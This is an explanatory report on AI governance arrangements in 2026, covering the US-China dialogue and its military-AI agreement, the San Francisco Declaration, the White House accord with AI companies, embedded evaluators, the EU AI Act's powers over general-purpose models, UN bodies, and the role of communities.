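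*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Reports of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders rather than a separate session of officials, so whether the dialogue met by November depends on whether the summit counts. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to come.

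The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) both attribute the agreement to him. Rediff also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which quoted Xi more vaguely on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Because Bessent's account is more precise than Xinhua's, the commitment is a weak basis for accusing either side of breaking it, and neither account mentions inspections.

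BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim deserves caution because, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting on the same day that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist regulation" of AI. Companies, allies and the other nuclear powers did not take part in these talks.

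### Two rival circles

Each power is also gathering partners. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration aims to protect sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Only five of Forethought's nine proposed founders signed. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, did not sign, while two Gulf monarchies did. The coalition Washington has assembled is based more on money and supply chains than on democracy.

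China presents itself as more willing than its rivals to share AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Poorer countries could keep copies of open models, but China would still decide how its companies train the next ones.

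### Pledges by companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the compute that other developers rent, did not sign, and no foreign government took part.

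Earlier that month Amodei had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they could watch models being built instead of testing finished ones. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Embedded evaluators could reveal a dangerous project much sooner than satellite photographs. They would be most useful to other countries if they reported to more than the company and its own government, but neither pledge guarantees this. A company can also withdraw a promise that it made alone, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

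### European law

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over AI of any body outside the United States and China. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

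OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed a voluntary code in 2025 that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds both companies anyway, which is its main difference from the White House accord.

European officials still cannot dictate what an American company trains. The law covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that used its best system only for its own research might avoid most of the law's requirements. A company could also leave the European market, and the Commission has strong reasons to avoid that.

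### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence about AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect laboratories or issue orders, and the panel's remit excludes military AI. In February 2026 the United States and one other country voted against the list of panel members.

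The UN represents more people than any of these other bodies but has the least power over the companies. Bostrom, writing before the General Assembly acted, called the UN's plans useful but modest, and thought an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites could take years or decades to build.

| Arrangement | Who agreed | Enforcement | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and alert channel | Two governments | None announced | Everyone else |
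| San Francisco Declaration | Ten governments | None reported | China, Taiwan, the Netherlands |
| White House accord | US president and six companies | Voluntary | Microsoft, Amazon, other governments |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company's own word | Other developers |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU member states | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of models | Non-EU countries |
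| UN panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | None | The US, by its vote against the panel |

### Where communities come in

These arrangements give communities only a small role. Under the EU's law, anyone who builds a product on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission about the model's maker, so a town that ran its own AI service might be able to do so. Community groups can speak at UN meetings. In Bostrom's model, a language group or a trade union could buy shares if it had the money.

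Forethought's project would give equity to states, partly in proportion to population, and let each state decide who benefits. New Zealand, a founding member, would represent Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recognition, but the broadcaster would hold no equity. Giving such groups a few votes might not help much, since a member with 5% of the votes can have no power. A veto limited to one matter, such as the use of a community's own recordings, would help more, and a great power would give up little by agreeing to it.
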